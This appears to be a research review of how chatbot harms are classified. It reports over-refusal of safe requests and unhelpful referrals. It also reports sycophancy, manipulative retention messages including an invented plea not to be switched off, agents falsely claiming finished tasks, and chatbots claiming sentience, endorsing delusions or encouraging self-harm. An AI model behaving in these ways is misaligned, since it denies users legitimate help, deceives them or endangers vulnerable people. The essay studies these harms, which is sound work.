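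In taxonomies of chatbot harm, "denial of service" means that the system is running normally but doesn't give someone what they asked for. In computer security, the term refers to an attack that floods a website or server with traffic so that legitimate users can't get through. "Refusal" would be a clearer name for the chatbot harm, but the survey's category covers more than refusals.

A chatbot may fail to answer because it can't or because its rules forbid it. *Cannot or Should Not?*, a 2024 workshop paper, argues that existing taxonomies often considered only the second reason. "I can't help with that" could mean that the chatbot has no access to a file or that the company has banned the subject, so the user may not know whether to upload the file again or give up.

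Some requests have no good direct answer. *Broadening the scope of noncompliance*, a paper from the AI research institute Ai2, gives the example "Name Earth's two moons", to which the best reply is that Earth has only one. A coder who labelled every unfulfilled instruction as denial of service would penalise a chatbot for this correction.

Tang and colleagues say a model refuses when it fails, openly or implicitly, to engage with a request in the way the user could expect in that context. This definition usefully includes evasive replies, but coders need to know what the user expected to apply it. "See a doctor" might satisfy someone who wanted to know whether a symptom was serious, but not P43, who had asked for ways to reduce anxiety.

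### Six forms of refusal and loss

Users report several different experiences that could all count as a loss of service. The examples here are invented:

| Form | Example | Who or what causes it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't help with that" | The model | Answer, or explain the limit |
| Referral in place of an answer | A hotline number when the user wanted a breathing exercise | The model | Answer the safe part and choose a suitable referral |
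| Partial or evasive reply | General advice about sleep after a question about a sleeping pill | The model | State what the reply leaves out |
| Filter block | A notice that the message breaks the rules | Often separate software that checks messages | Correct the filter and let users contest its decisions |
| Account ban | The user can't log in or see old conversations | The company or its automated moderation | An appeal to a person |
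| Withdrawal of a model | A familiar chatbot disappears or changes its manner | The company | Notice, a transition period and a copy of the conversations |

The first four belong in one category because the user asked for something and didn't get it. This includes filter blocks, which may come from different software, because users seldom know whether the model or a filter produced the message. Bans and withdrawals belong in a separate category for loss of access, because they don't depend on any particular request and rewording the chatbot's replies wouldn't restore access.

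Partial replies are the hardest to classify. *Blind Refusal* (2026), which examines requests for help getting around rules, asks coders whether the reply would enable the user to do what they had asked about. If not, coders distinguish brief refusals from longer replies that sympathise, lecture or suggest other channels. This prevents a long, polite reply from being counted as help merely because of its length, but it also puts replies that offer a useful alternative in the same category as lectures.

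*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) distinguishes offering an alternative from providing one. "I can help with another topic" is only an offer, while a reply that declines to recommend a dose but explains how to read the medicine's label gives the user information they can use. A taxonomy of harm should keep this distinction because the two replies could affect a distressed person very differently.

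### Measuring over-refusal

The over-refusal rate is the share of safe requests that a chatbot refuses:

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{safe requests refused}}{\text{safe requests asked}}$$

Researchers need to report the over-refusal rate with the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the chatbot answers. A chatbot that refused everything would have a perfect harmful compliance rate of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%.

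Suppose a filter gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, and the chatbot refuses any request at or above a threshold. In an invented set of 1,000 requests, 950 are safe and 50 are harmful:

| Threshold | Safe requests refused | Over-refusal rate | Harmful requests answered | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 1.1% | 30 | 60% |
| 60 | 29 | 3.1% | 15 | 30% |
| 40 | 76 | 8.0% | 7 | 14% |
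| 20 | 190 | 20.0% | 2 | 4% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 blocks another 15 harmful requests and 19 safe ones. Lowering it from 40 to 20 blocks only five more harmful requests but another 114 safe ones, or about 23 for each harmful one. A company might accept that trade-off for questions about biological weapons but not for questions about anxiety. A more accurate filter could block more harmful requests and fewer safe ones.

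The example also shows why the over-refusal rate can't be inferred from complaints. At a threshold of 40, the chatbot refuses 119 requests, and 76 of them (64%) are safe. Most people who complain about a refusal could therefore be right, even though the chatbot answers 92% of safe requests.

Early benchmarks tested this with safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. XSTest (2023) has 250 such prompts, including a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. OR-Bench (2024) extended the idea to 80,000 machine-generated prompts. Tang and colleagues object that refusal benchmarks usually consist of single messages and define harm vaguely. Single-message benchmarks can't measure how a refusal affects someone who has spent ten messages describing a trauma.

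The over-refusal rate also depends on whether coders count partial replies as refusals. If a chatbot flatly refuses four of 100 safe requests and gives long but unhelpful replies to another 11, its rate is 4% counting only the flat refusals and 15% counting both.

This problem has become more important since OpenAI introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier safety training largely taught models to answer or refuse based on the request. The newer method assesses the reply instead, penalising unsafe content and rewarding safe replies for being helpful. A chatbot asked about an overdose, for example, might describe the warning signs and urge the user to get emergency help, but leave out the lethal dose.

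Safe completions make sense when innocent and dangerous users ask the same question in the same words. But they can reduce the number of flat refusals without giving users more of what they need. Tang and colleagues count a safe completion as a refusal when it redirects the conversation to a different topic.

### Softer refusals

The wording of a refusal affects how people judge it. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four refusal styles in two studies, one on requests beyond the system's technical abilities and one on requests that its policies prohibited. The baseline was a brief denial without a reason. The other three gave a factual explanation, diverted the user to something else or expressed an opinion.

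Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style. This supports adding a next step to a refusal, but the step has to suit the person, unlike the suicide hotline P36 was given.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tested a wider range of responses with 480 participants, who judged 3,840 pairs of questions and replies. Partial compliance, which gives general information but no details that someone could act on, reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Users' motives made little difference to their judgements, so a refusal may annoy someone with a harmless purpose as much as someone with a harmful one.

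The researchers also examined how nine models responded, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One set of questions seemed harmless unless the user had a malicious motive, and another seemed harmful unless the context made them safe. Each model received the questions with no motive, a benign motive and a malicious one. GPT-4o then sorted the replies into five strategies, from full compliance to direct refusal. The models also used strategies between those two extremes, but they used partial compliance less often than other ways of refusing.

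Training may be one reason. The researchers found that reward models, which score replies during training, undervalued partial compliance. But the nine chatbots are now old, and OpenAI designed safe completions to produce partially compliant replies.

User ratings can't show how much a chatbot should reveal. People may prefer partial compliance because it gives them more of what they asked for, whether or not that is safe. Satisfaction studies also can't measure the harm that refusals prevent.

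An explanation does not always soften a refusal. Zappavigna (2025) found in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* that chatbots often began by apologising and then moralised. The categories in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* help to separate the parts of such a reply. A chatbot can express concern for the user, call the request wrong, state a general moral principle or say that it is only an AI, and it can do all four in one message. Someone who asks about self-harm because they are worried about a friend may welcome the concern but resent being told that their request is wrong.

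Researchers who compare "explained" with "unexplained" refusals need to describe what the explanations contain. A chatbot might say "I can't assess whether these two medicines are safe together because I don't know your medical history", which gives a relevant reason, or "It is important to use medicines responsibly", which makes the refusal longer without explaining it.

### When users want both help and limits

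Refusals and referrals had hurt people surveyed by Chandra and colleagues, but W2, a member of their workshop panel, wanted chatbots to refuse more often. W2 called for filters to ensure that AI systems "just don't engage" on medical advice and say they aren't medical professionals. W2 also thought that only a specialised model, studied for a long time, should discuss mental health.

Others, such as W7, put empathy and clarifying questions first. The workshop's recommendations combined the two views: a chatbot should disengage safely, but only after explaining what it can do and, where necessary, suggesting other resources.

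Part of the conflict comes from the study's design. The survey covered only harmful episodes, so it left out refusals that saved someone from dangerous advice. Workshop members, by contrast, considered how to prevent harm to Alex, a fictional user. In one branch of his story, Alex asks for urgent help, but the chatbot says it can't assist further and ends the conversation, and he feels abandoned. The recommendation to disengage safely is hard to apply unless it specifies how a chatbot should avoid that outcome.

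The subject of the request also matters. W2 was talking about medical advice, while Jane, in the vignette about alcohol cravings, wanted ways to get through the night. A chatbot can help with a craving without prescribing a drug. But a person who asks for coping techniques may still need urgent medical care, because alcohol withdrawal can be dangerous.

The survey cases allow a rough test of whether an explanation and a next step would resolve the conflict. The last two columns are judgements about what might have helped:

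| Participant | What happened | Would an explanation help? | What might a better next step be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P43 | Asked for help with anxiety and got a recommendation to see a doctor | Yes, especially for the question about medication | An anxiety technique to try now, and a pharmacist or doctor for the medication |
| P36 | Asked for help with alcohol abuse and got a suicide hotline | Only a little, because the referral was for a different problem | Advice on when withdrawal is an emergency, an alcohol service and help with the craving |
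| P230 | Got a suggestion of therapy that they couldn't afford | Only a little, because cost was the obstacle | A free or low-cost service and some support in the meantime |

An explanation would have helped P43 most, who complained about the unjustified refusal. The other two needed a different referral. All three also needed help during the conversation, which a referral alone couldn't provide. The workshop similarly recommended finding services in the user's region and using techniques such as reflective listening until professional help was available.

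This compromise doesn't satisfy W2's strictest demand, because a chatbot that answers the safe part of a question is engaging with the subject. Chandra and colleagues don't resolve the dilemma that answering may cause harm, while refusing may reinforce the stigma that already discourages people from seeking help. W6 described users who begin, "I know I'm not supposed to use AI for this, but...". A refusal could confirm their sense of having done something wrong.

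### How users and clinicians judge refusals

To study refusals, Tang and colleagues surveyed 21 mental-health professionals and 32 people who used chatbots for mental-health support, then interviewed ten professionals and six users. Thirteen of the surveyed users had experienced a refusal.

Survey participants read scenarios based on news reports and Reddit posts and rated each refusal's psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 (SD 1.70) and users' averaged 3.64 (SD 1.92), both close to the midpoint. If each person had given one rating, the difference of 0.43 would be smaller than its standard error of about 0.50. The survey therefore provides little evidence that professionals in general view refusals more favourably than users do.

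Participants expected refusals to do more good in the long term (average rating 4.07) than in the first few hours (3.49). This fits the idea that a refusal may upset someone but lead them to better help. However, participants were only predicting what would happen to the people in the scenarios, and nobody followed up to see whether those people found a therapist. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the online cases they collected were negative, since people seldom post about a refusal that went well.

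Based on the interviews, they divided the experience of a refusal into five stages: the user's expectations, the event that triggers the refusal, its wording, any referral and what happens afterwards. Even a well-explained refusal may come after the user has disclosed something painful in the belief that the chatbot would help. Telling users about the chatbot's limits earlier would let them decide what to share.

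Tang and colleagues also recommend checking what the user intends before refusing, choosing suitable resources and continuing to offer support afterwards. Participants helped develop these proposals, but the interviewers had shown them six recommendations based on the survey, so their agreement could partly reflect what they were shown. The researchers did not test whether following the proposals would improve users' mental health.

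### What Reddit users lose

The Reddit analysis by Rowe and colleagues has a broad category for platform governance, moderation and redress. It contains these labels:

| Subcategory | Count |
|---|---|
| Over-censorship | 24,513 |
| No access to human support or an appeal | 22,796 |
| Wrongful account bans | 19,690 |
| Changes to a service without consent | 10,340 |
| No specific subcategory | 365 |
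| Total | 77,704 |

Rowe and colleagues describe the total as a count of unique posts, but it equals the sum of the rows. A post about a ban could also complain that nobody at the company would answer an appeal, so some posts may have been counted twice. If every ban post also had the label for missing human support, the category would contain at most 58,014 unique posts.

Only the over-censorship label corresponds closely to refusals. It covers safety systems that block harmless prompts, creative writing or educational questions. Its 24,513 posts are about 4% of the 575,000 in the collection, but this isn't an over-refusal rate because nobody knows how many safe requests the users made. The label also depends on the user's account of what the system blocked. Someone who calls a violent story harmless may leave out the passage that triggered the filter.

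Referrals have no heading of their own, so a post about an unwanted hotline number might end up under over-censorship, psychological distress or user frustration, depending on what the writer emphasised. Searching only the over-censorship posts would therefore miss some experiences that the survey classifies as denial of service.

The other labels cover much more than chatbots that decline to answer. Automated moderation on any platform can wrongly ban a user, and a company whose main product has nothing to do with AI can have an unhelpful customer-service bot. Posts about these problems are better evidence about access and appeals than about refusals. For someone who has lost an account, the most useful change may be access to a person who can review the decision, rather than a more empathetic message.

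### Grief when a model disappears

A company can also take away a chatbot that someone has grown attached to. Rowe and colleagues classified 8,477 posts, about 1.5% of their collection, as grief over losing an AI companion or over a change in its personality. More than half of these posts came from the forums r/CharacterAI, r/ChatGPTcomplaints and r/ChatGPT.

The largest peaks came in August 2025 and February 2026. In August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, then brought it back after users protested. It retired GPT-4o permanently in February. Smaller peaks coincided with changes at Character.AI, which restricted users under 18 in October 2025 and phased out older chat models in April and May 2026.

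These changes probably prompted many of the posts, given the close timing. But one user may have written several posts, so the peaks don't show how many people posted. They also don't show how long the grief lasted or whether it disrupted anyone's life. Publicity about a withdrawal could also encourage people to describe a loss they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

The posts describe at least two kinds of loss. Rowe and colleagues paraphrased their examples to protect the writers' privacy. In one, a user remembers months of jokes and philosophical discussions and describes lasting grief for the model. In another, the writer says they never wanted an AI friend but miss the model's tone and want to be able to choose it. The first resembles bereavement, while the second is closer to a complaint about losing a valued tool. Labelling both "grief" makes them easy to confuse.

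Keeping every old model available would avoid some of this distress, but it could preserve harmful behaviour. OpenAI had withdrawn an April 2025 update to GPT-4o for excessive flattery. Users who miss an older model may partly miss the agreeableness that a company has good reason to reduce. Age restrictions create a similar problem, since a company may have to end some young people's access to protect them.

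Rowe and colleagues point to proposals for advance notice, gradual withdrawal and readable copies of old conversations. These measures would give users time to adjust and a record of what they had shared, but they might not prevent grief. Users had already lost GPT-4o once and got it back, so they knew it could disappear, but posts about grief still peaked when OpenAI retired it for good in February 2026.

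## Where the categories overlap

People who grieve for a withdrawn model may miss its flattery, its human-like manner or both, and a coder who can tick only one box has to guess. Taxonomies settle such choices differently, so a behaviour can have its own category in one list and sit inside a larger category in another:

| Taxonomy | How it arranges the behaviours | What mainly decides the category |
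|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Replika screenshots | Gaslighting is a tactic of manipulation, beside emotional blackmail and pressure to buy things | Means: what the chatbot does, and how openly |
| Chandra and colleagues, survey | Sycophancy ("over-accommodation") belongs to the manipulation group; gaslighting is an example of "persuasive behaviour" | Means and effect: persuasive behaviour has to make users doubt themselves |
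| DarkBench | Sycophancy and human-likeness are dark patterns, beside tactics for retaining users | Motive: the design serves the provider |
| Alberts and colleagues, on respect | Flattery can be a form of infantilisation; guilt-tripping is manipulation | Effect: how the interaction harms the person |
| The LINDDUN-based privacy framework | Gaslighting and telling users what they want to hear both interfere with personal decisions | Effect: what the user loses |

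Suppose a companion app writes to a user on the last day of her free trial, "Nobody understands music like you do. Please don't let them switch me off tonight." A coder who classifies messages by the means used can work from the text alone, which contains flattery, an appeal to pity and a hint that the chatbot has something to lose. To classify it by effect, the coder would also need to know whether she felt patronised, bought a subscription, or laughed and closed the app, and to classify it by motive, whether the company wrote or rewarded such messages to sell subscriptions.

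Percentages from different taxonomies rarely measure the same thing. For example, Zhang and colleagues count "I'll do anything to make you stay with me" as control, because the clinginess is overt, and jealousy about the user's human relationships as manipulation, because it works through guilt. DarkBench's category for retaining users could include both behaviours.

Alberts and colleagues describe three ways an interaction can do harm, and say they can overlap. It can hurt the person directly, influence what they do, or wear them down through repetition. Flattery could do all three if it patronised a user, helped to sell her a subscription and, after months, left her unable to judge her own work. They also call it misleading when an agent claims to have finished a task that it hasn't. A person in Pennsylvania who complained to the FTC about the same conduct called it gaslighting.

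Categories that sound like opposites can overlap. Survey participant P2 wanted help with a problem in a friendship, and the chatbot was so cheerful that it dismissed the problem. Chandra and colleagues classify this as excessive positivity. But their definition of denial of service includes failing to acknowledge a user's problem, so an overly cheerful response can have the same effect as a refusal.

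### A refusal that counted as erasure

Participant P206 asked about the past treatment of enslaved Black women, and the chatbot flagged the question as inappropriate abuse of the platform. This gave P206 the impression that the chatbot considered Black women's treatment and position in society less deserving of attention. Chandra and colleagues classified this as erasure, which they define as removing, obscuring or altering information, specifically by omitting the experiences of people with a particular identity.

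The episode fits the definition of denial of service just as well, because the chatbot refused to answer a reasonable question. Calling a history question "abuse" could also count as disrespect, another of the 19 behaviours.

Erasure is the most informative single label because it preserves what the question was about. But someone counting refusals would miss this case. The refusal and erasure labels also belong to different groups.

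Coders need separate labels for refusal and erasure because either can occur without the other. A chatbot that declines to explain how to stop a computer program has refused, but it hasn't erased anyone. If it writes a long history of plantation life that never mentions women, it has erased them while still answering the request.

A single report also can't show why the chatbot refused. A researcher could find out by asking it 100 questions about the treatment of enslaved Black women and 100 equally graphic questions about other atrocities. If it refused 30 of the first set and 29 of the second, its filter would probably be too sensitive to violence in general. If it refused 30 of the first and 5 of the second, it would be treating the subjects unequally, and making the whole filter more lenient might not remove the difference. P206's impression would be understandable in either case, because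 a user sees only their own refusal.

### Flattery that keeps a user paying

Flattery can be a means of manipulation, but each can occur without the other. These invented messages come from a companion app whose user writes weak poems and is thinking of cancelling her subscription:

| Message | Sycophancy? | Manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the best poem I've read all year." | Yes | Not on this evidence |
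| "A talent like yours deserves Premium. Upgrade and I'll help you get published." | Yes | Yes, it uses unearned praise to sell something |
| "I'll be so lonely if you cancel." | No | Yes, it works through guilt and a doubtful claim about feelings |
| "If you cancel, you'll lose your saved chats on Friday." (This is true.) | No | No, it gives her a relevant fact |

Praise that never mentions money is harder to classify. Suppose the user renews her subscription for three years because the app praises everything she writes. If the company trained the chatbot to increase renewals, there was a commercial incentive behind the praise, which is one of the tests for manipulation. If the chatbot learned to flatter from users' ratings, the extra revenue may be a by-product. Her experience, her report and her chat log could be identical in both cases.

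Zhang and colleagues found that Replika prompted users in conversation to buy virtual outfits, subscribe to premium features and upgrade to more advanced relationship tiers. Selling a closer relationship combines human-likeness with sales pressure, so a coder who had to choose one category would leave the other unrecorded.

Participant P137's complaint could also fit several categories. P137 wrote that their Replika talked like a human and tried to send blurred photos and sound clips. Chandra and colleagues classify this as inappropriate content, but P137 also mentions human-likeness. If the app charged to unblur the photos, sending them was also a sales tactic.

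When the motive is unknown, a coder can record the flattery as a behaviour, the payments as an impact and manipulation as "possible", which keeps the suspicion on record without treating it as a finding. Morrin and colleagues used a similar option when they coded reports of harm, letting raters mark most items as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent.

### Overlap in full chat logs

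User reports usually describe the worst moments of a conversation, while full logs also show how often behaviours occur together in the rest of it. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some participants answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The team excluded logs with no evidence of delusions.

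The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes, which they reduced to 28. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read every message along with the three messages before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each relevant code fitted. A code counted as present if it scored 7 or higher, or 9 or higher for some codes. The researchers checked 20 messages per code by hand.

This table gives the average rate across participants, so the person whose log contains 31% of all the messages doesn't dominate. The last column shows how many of the model's positive labels in the check the human majority confirmed:

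| What the chatbot did | Category in the study | Share of its messages | Labels confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | Sycophancy | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Brought up awakening, emergence or other metaphysical themes | Delusional content | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas | Sycophancy | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its abilities | Delusional content | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
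| Summarised what the user had written | Sycophancy | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | Delusional content | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied sentience | Delusional content | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | Relationship | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The shares add up to 277%, so the average chatbot message carried about 2.8 of these eight labels. Many of those labels were wrong, and reducing each share in line with the last column lowers the average to about 1.8. The checks are too small for a precise correction, but overlap was clearly normal in these logs.

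The correction matters most for grand significance. If people confirmed only four in 13 of those labels across all the logs, the rate would fall from 37.5% to about 12%. The rate for claims of sentience would fall only slightly, from 21.2% to about 20%.

Moore and colleagues report that more than 70% of chatbot messages showed sycophancy, though they give the figure as more than 80% in their introduction. Both figures depend on a broad definition that counts even a neutral summary of the user's words as sycophancy. Such summaries are also part of reflective listening, which counsellors use to show that they have understood someone, and which the workshop members in the survey study recommended for chatbots. A reply that Moore and colleagues count as sycophantic could therefore be one that the workshop members would recommend.

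The boundary between flattery and human-likeness is inconsistent even within the log study. One code covers claims that the chatbot understands or supports the user as nobody else does. The main text lists it under sycophancy, but the table of results puts it under relationship. Either category is defensible, since such a claim flatters the user and presents the chatbot as a close friend.

Moore and colleagues also examined what followed particular messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, they report, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it in the next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. These multiples must be ratios of odds, not of probabilities. Of all the messages, including the users' own, 12.9% were chatbot claims of sentience. If messages were independent, as the researchers assume for their baseline, the chance of at least one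 claim in any three messages would be

$$1-(1-0.129)^3 \approx 0.34$$

and 3.9 times 34% is more than 100%. Multiplying the odds by 3.9 instead raises the chance from 34% to about 67%. The probability therefore roughly doubles, which is still a strong association.

The association doesn't show whether the user or the chatbot acted first. A user's declaration of love might prompt the chatbot to claim feelings, but earlier claims by the chatbot might have encouraged the declaration. In one log, the human-like behaviour began when a user writing a screenplay asked the chatbot to play a recurring character. The user developed romantic feelings after the chatbot produced love letters.

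Conversations also continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages at the same relative position. Affection may keep people talking, or people who like long conversations may be the ones who have romantic ones. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it doesn't adjust for differences between participants. Because every participant had been harmed, the study also can't show whether these combinations are rarer among people who use chatbots without being harmed.

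### Validating or contradicting a delusion

A chatbot that agrees with a delusion may strengthen it, but one that contradicts it may make the person feel gaslit, like Raj in the survey study's vignette. Contradiction may also fail to weaken the delusion, because psychiatrists define delusions partly by their resistance to conflicting evidence.

A chatbot can make both mistakes at once, validating a belief while undermining the user's reasons for doubting it. One participant in the log study was discussing AI sentience and cited articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence against it. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the participant that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others had worked hard to suppress.

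To avoid both mistakes, a reply must separate the person's feelings from whether the belief is true. How it should treat the belief depends on the information available to the chatbot.

If someone like Raj asks about noises at home, the chatbot could write, "That sounds frightening. I can't hear your home, so I can't tell you whether the noise is real. Is there someone you trust who could listen with you?" This reply avoids both confirming an intruder and telling Raj that his mind is playing tricks on him. If he seemed to be in danger, the chatbot would also need to direct him to urgent help.

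If a user claimed to have invented faster-than-light travel, as one participant did, answering "I can't tell" would be evasive, because the chatbot can check the physics and point out which step fails. By Kirk-Giannini's test for gaslighting, telling the user "this equation doesn't follow" gives them much less reason to doubt their mind than telling them "you're imagining things".

When the belief is about the chatbot itself, the chatbot may have supplied much of the evidence for it. AI sentience was a theme in about half of the 19 logs, and in 47 of the 102 reports in which Morrin and colleagues found delusions. The most direct remedy is for the chatbot to stop claiming to have feelings and to correct any earlier claims that it did.

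A late correction can itself feel like gaslighting, as the complaint to the FTC from Washington state showed. The chatbot would do better to take responsibility for the change, for example by saying, "I told you yesterday that your theory was sound, and I was wrong." This confirms the user's memory while withdrawing the claim, whereas "You must have misunderstood me" would cast doubt on that memory.

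The logs contain some evidence that a chatbot can support a person without endorsing what they say. Moore and colleagues manually confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to harm themselves. In the next three messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4%. Because these percentages add up to 122.6%, it did both in at least 22.6% of cases.

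The chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged them in a third of cases according to one passage of the paper and in 17% according to another. Both figures for violence are doubtful, because people checked ten of the messages that the labelling model had marked as facilitating violence and confirmed only three.

Suicidal thoughts also differ from delusions because a chatbot can discourage suicide without disputing anything the person believes. Neither Moore and colleagues nor Chandra and colleagues tested replies that accept a feeling but question a delusion, so it is unclear how people in Raj's position would react to them.

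### Training a chatbot to be warm

It is also hard to teach a model to separate feelings from beliefs. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models on warmer versions of existing replies for *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The rewritten replies had to express empathy, offer reassurance, validate the user's feelings and sound like a message to a trusted friend. They also had to keep all factual details and technical accuracy the same, and could be only slightly longer. The warmer models still made more mistakes and were more sycophantic.

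These instructions did not ask for agreement with false claims. If the rewritten replies kept the facts intact, as instructed, the models changed the substance of their answers as well as the manner. One possible reason is that models learn from text written by people, who often avoid correcting someone they are comforting.

The instructions also combine behaviours that taxonomies separate. Writing as if to a trusted friend is a form of human-likeness, while reassurance and validation are close to what Moore and colleagues code as sycophancy. It is therefore impossible to tell from the overall effect of such training which of these behaviours caused the errors.

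These results are consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a warm tone alone didn't change how people judged a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues changed the tone of individual replies but not their position, while training can change both in every reply a model writes. Coders should therefore label warmth and endorsement separately, because with a single label for "agreeable" replies they couldn't tell whether training for one had increased the other.

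### How well coders agree

If categories overlap, coders may disagree about the label even when they agree about what happened. These studies measured agreement between people before any discussion to settle their differences:

| Study | What coders labelled | Full agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 13 behaviours in Replika excerpts | – | Over 0.67 for every category |
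| Morrin and colleagues | Chatbot validated beliefs | 73.5% | 0.52 |
| Morrin and colleagues | Chatbot challenged beliefs | 95.1% | 0.45 |
| Morrin and colleagues | Chatbot encouraged harm | 83.8% | 0.44 |
| Moore and colleagues | All 28 codes | 73.8% | 0.61 |
| Moore and colleagues | Chatbot claimed or implied sentience | 85% | 0.79 |
| Moore and colleagues | Chatbot attributed grand significance | 60% | 0.17 |

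Moore and colleagues had three raters per message, so full agreement means all three gave the same answer. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which works for more than two raters.

Sentience seems easier to identify than grand significance, although each figure is based on only 20 messages. When a chatbot writes "I believe in you, with every ounce of my soul", coders can point to a specific claim. For grand significance, they must judge whether praise is grand enough to count. The three raters never all agreed that a message attributed grand significance to the user.

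Agreement between raters also varied by category in the reports that Morrin and colleagues coded. It was perfect on whether a report described a death by suicide, but kappa was only 0.27 for harm to others.

The kappas for challenging and validating beliefs are similar, but they reflect different problems. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement that the researchers would have expected by chance:

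$$\text{chance agreement}=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

For challenged beliefs, this is (0.951 − 0.45) / 0.55, or about 91%. The raters differed on about nine of the 185 reports, but so few reports mentioned a challenge that these disagreements reduced kappa sharply. For validated beliefs, chance agreement was about 45%, and the raters differed on about 49 reports. A third rater settled the disagreements and gave each item one final label, but this didn't make the accounts clearer.

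How researchers choose the sample also affects kappa. In Moore and colleagues' check, the language model had given the relevant label to half of the messages, and the other half were chosen at random. Kappa was 0.44 for the labelled half and 0.56 for the random half, but 0.61 for both together. Mixing many likely positives with many clear negatives made the coders look more consistent than they were in either half.

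Language models have similar difficulties. Their agreement with human coders (kappa) was 0.66 for GPT-4o on Replika excerpts and 0.57 for Gemini on the full logs.

Rowe and colleagues used a more lenient check for their Reddit posts. Two researchers looked at the model's codes and judged whether each was correct. They accepted 80% to 100% of the codes on five of the six features, such as who was affected and how serious the harm seemed. On the sixth, who had been using the AI tool, they accepted 67%, and many posts left this unclear. Accepting a plausible code is easier than choosing the same one independently, so these percentages don't measure how often two people would agree if they coded the posts from scratch.

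### When to allow several labels

When each report can have only one label, the count for each category depends on an arbitrary rule for reports that fit more than one. Suppose that 40 of 100 reports describe only sycophancy, 30 only manipulation and 30 both. If coders must choose one label, they could record anywhere from 30 to 60 cases of manipulation, depending on how they label the mixed reports. If they can choose both, they will record 70 cases of sycophancy and 60 of manipulation. That makes 130 labels for 100 reports, so researchers need to publish both totals and avoid presenting the labels as shares of a whole.

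Coders should be able to apply several labels to a report when each has its own evidence. P206's account supports "refusal" because the chatbot didn't answer, and "erasure" because of what the question was about. Requiring a quotation or a stated fact for every label would discourage coders from applying every loosely related one. In the log study, Gemini applied some codes far too freely even though it had to supply quotations for its labels, so people would still need to check a sample.

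Coders shouldn't have to tick both a category and its subcategory. If gaslighting is a manipulation tactic, software can add the manipulation label to any report marked as gaslighting and count that report once in the manipulation total.

A single main label still makes sense when a company has to send each complaint to one team. The codebook should then include a rule for choosing it, such as giving priority to the most urgent danger, and coders should keep the other labels as secondary ones. A report that a chatbot flattered someone and encouraged self-harm would go to the crisis team and still be counted under sycophancy.

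Giving each report several labels also lets researchers study which behaviours occur together, but collections of complaints can give the wrong answer. In the invented set of 100 reports, 70 involve sycophancy and 60 involve manipulation, so we would expect 42 to involve both by chance. Only 30 do, so the two behaviours seem to occur together less often than chance predicts. This happens because the set leaves out every conversation that involved neither. Adding 200 harmless conversations would reduce the overlap expected by chance to 14, and the same 30 reports would then show that the behaviours tend to occur together.

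## What user reports and their taxonomies miss

To report a harm, a user must notice that something went wrong, blame the chatbot and tell somebody. If any of these steps is missing, a taxonomy built from user reports will leave out the harm, however carefully coders classify the reports.

### Harm the user does not notice

The Human Line Project, the support group that also supplied some of the full chat logs, collects accounts through a form on its website, where people can write about themselves or someone close to them. Morrin and colleagues screened the 237 responses submitted between August 2025 and February 2026 and kept 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. Close relatives wrote 40 of the second-hand accounts and partners wrote 27. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each account.

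| What the account mentions | First-hand | Second-hand | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | +53.9 |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | +37.9 |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% | +28.9 |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% | +2.2 |
| The chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% | −12.3 |
| The chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% | −20.0 |

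Loss of insight means someone no longer recognises that they are unwell. Morrin and colleagues suggest two reasons why relatives mention it more often. People in an acute delusional episode may be unable to see or describe their own state. Someone who thinks a chatbot has chosen them for a mission is unlikely to report this as a delusion. Alternatively, relatives may write mainly about the most severe or conspicuous cases.

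The hospital figures are evidence that severity is not the whole explanation, because we would expect more admissions if the relatives' cases were much worse. But some severe cases can appear only in second-hand accounts, as the four deaths by suicide did.

The questionnaires may also explain part of the gap. The form for relatives asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves and listed isolation among the harms to tick, while users may have had no such prompt. Earlier psychiatric diagnoses show how large this effect can be. The relatives' form never asked about them, and 8.9% of second-hand accounts mentioned one, compared with 54.7% of first-hand accounts.

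Relatives can see that someone has stopped leaving the house, but not what the chatbot wrote, and only one of the 90 second-hand accounts described it encouraging harm. A relative may also be giving their own side of a dispute, and 11 of these accounts mention divorce. The best evidence would be a user's account, a relative's account and the chat log for the same episode. Getting all three would be difficult, because people who distrust their family may refuse to share private conversations.

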